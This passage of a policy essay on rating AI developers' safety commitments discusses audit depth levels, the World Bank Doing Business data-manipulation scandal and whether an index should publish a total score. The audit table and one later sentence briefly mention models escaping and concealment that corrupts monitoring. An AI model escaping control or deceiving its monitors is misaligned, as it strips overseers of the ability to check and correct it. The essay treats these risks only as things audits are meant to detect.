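| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
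| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Careless practice, selective use of favourable tests | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

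At level 1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At level 2, they also repeat a sample of its tests, read records of its decisions and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of advanced AI and, soon, level 2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits.

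An index could base its verification score on these levels, but it should score the depth of an audit separately from its findings. If a level 2 audit finds that a company skipped its own tests, the company gets a high verification score and a low practice score. With a single score for "audited safety", a company could benefit from choosing a shallow audit that finds nothing. A company that hires an auditor should get no verification points until the auditor has reported.

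Deeper audits would also make counts of disclosed break-ins more useful. At level 2, auditors see samples of testing records and information on past incidents, which could let them estimate how often models escape.

Two further rules would make the verification score more reliable. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, so the index should remove credit for an audit once the company replaces the audited model. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, because a company may look for a lenient auditor.

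### Pressure on the publisher

An influential index attracts pressure from the bodies it rates. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a business, and covered 190 economies by the last edition. The Bank paused the series after staff reported data irregularities in June 2020, and ended it in 2021.

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed what happened for the bank's board. In October 2017, the finished report ranked China 85th, down from 78th a year earlier. Chinese officials had complained about their ranking, and the bank was in sensitive negotiations with member governments over new capital. Aides to the bank's president asked the team to try adding Hong Kong's data, which would have raised China to 70th, but management ruled that out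 for political reasons. Another option was to count only the better of China's two cities, but that would have raised other countries too.

The team's leaders then looked for data points that were open to reasonable question and could be changed with the least damage to the rest of the report. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. Changing three of these data points raised China's score by nearly one point and put it back in 78th place. Machen and colleagues attributed the changes to pressure from the president's office and from the chief executive at the time, Kristalina Georgieva. She told Devex that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role.

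The law on secured loans was useful because experts could defend either answer. Ratings of AI developers involve many similar judgements, such as whether a vague sentence earns 25% or 50%. SaferAI's scores for Meta and Google DeepMind differ by only one point.

Written rules would have made the changes harder to make. Before the 2020 edition, a manager withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan and rushed through a new method that lowered the country's score further. Staff said the late change broke the bank's policy, but nobody could produce a written rule against it. The bank also sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their results, a conflict of interest like SaferAI's over G42.

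Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, restricted access to the rankings before publication, regular outside audits and open data. An index of AI developers could go further and freeze every score before anyone calculates a rank. It could then publish any later change, along with the reason and the name of whoever requested it. Its publisher should not advise the companies it rates.

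Governments could also improve their *Doing Business* results without helping businesses much. An article in The New Times describes aid projects that aimed to cut the days needed to register a business, regardless of the real obstacles. An AI developer could likewise add sentences to its framework to match a published rubric. Keeping the rubric secret would prevent that, but then companies and readers could not challenge the scores. Giving promises their own score limits the damage, because the added sentences raise only that score.

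### Whether to publish a total

The World Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, called Business Ready, has no overall score. It scores countries on three broad areas and ten topics, and sorts them into five equal groups on each. Such groups would have made the changes of 2017 pointless, because the middle group of 190 economies runs from 77th to 114th and China would have been in it at either 85th or 78th. But a change can still move a country into another group, and adding Hong Kong's data would have moved China into the one above.

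There is a strong case for leaving out the total when the parts of an index measure different things. Any single ranking of A, B and C depends mostly on the weights the publisher chose, and a total lets good results elsewhere offset a broken promise.

Defenders of a single grade reply that nobody reads a table of separate scores. The economist Justin Sandefur told Devex that *Doing Business* was such a "marquee product" that it drove policy conversations, though not necessarily ones that reflected the views of the bank's experts. According to Asia Times, critics of Business Ready find its results fragmented and harder to interpret. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants its index to put companies' reputations at risk, and a failing grade is harder for a company to ignore than a long table of scores.

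Press coverage of the AI Safety Index suggests that an index does not need a total score to attract attention. Fortune (2025) compared the December 2025 edition to a bad report card, but singled out the Ds and Fs for existential safety as perhaps the most glaring result. Axios's headline on the July 2026 edition was about companies retreating from their pledges. Both outlets emphasized specific findings, but two articles are thin evidence, and the overall grades may have helped to attract the reporters.

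An index of commitment should therefore publish the three scores and the range of ranks instead of a single total. Some journalists will average the scores anyway, so the publisher should offer a calculator that shows how the ranking changes with the weights. Three grades can still fit in a headline. If a company gets a B for promise, a C for practice and an F for verification, readers can see how little outside evidence supports the first two.
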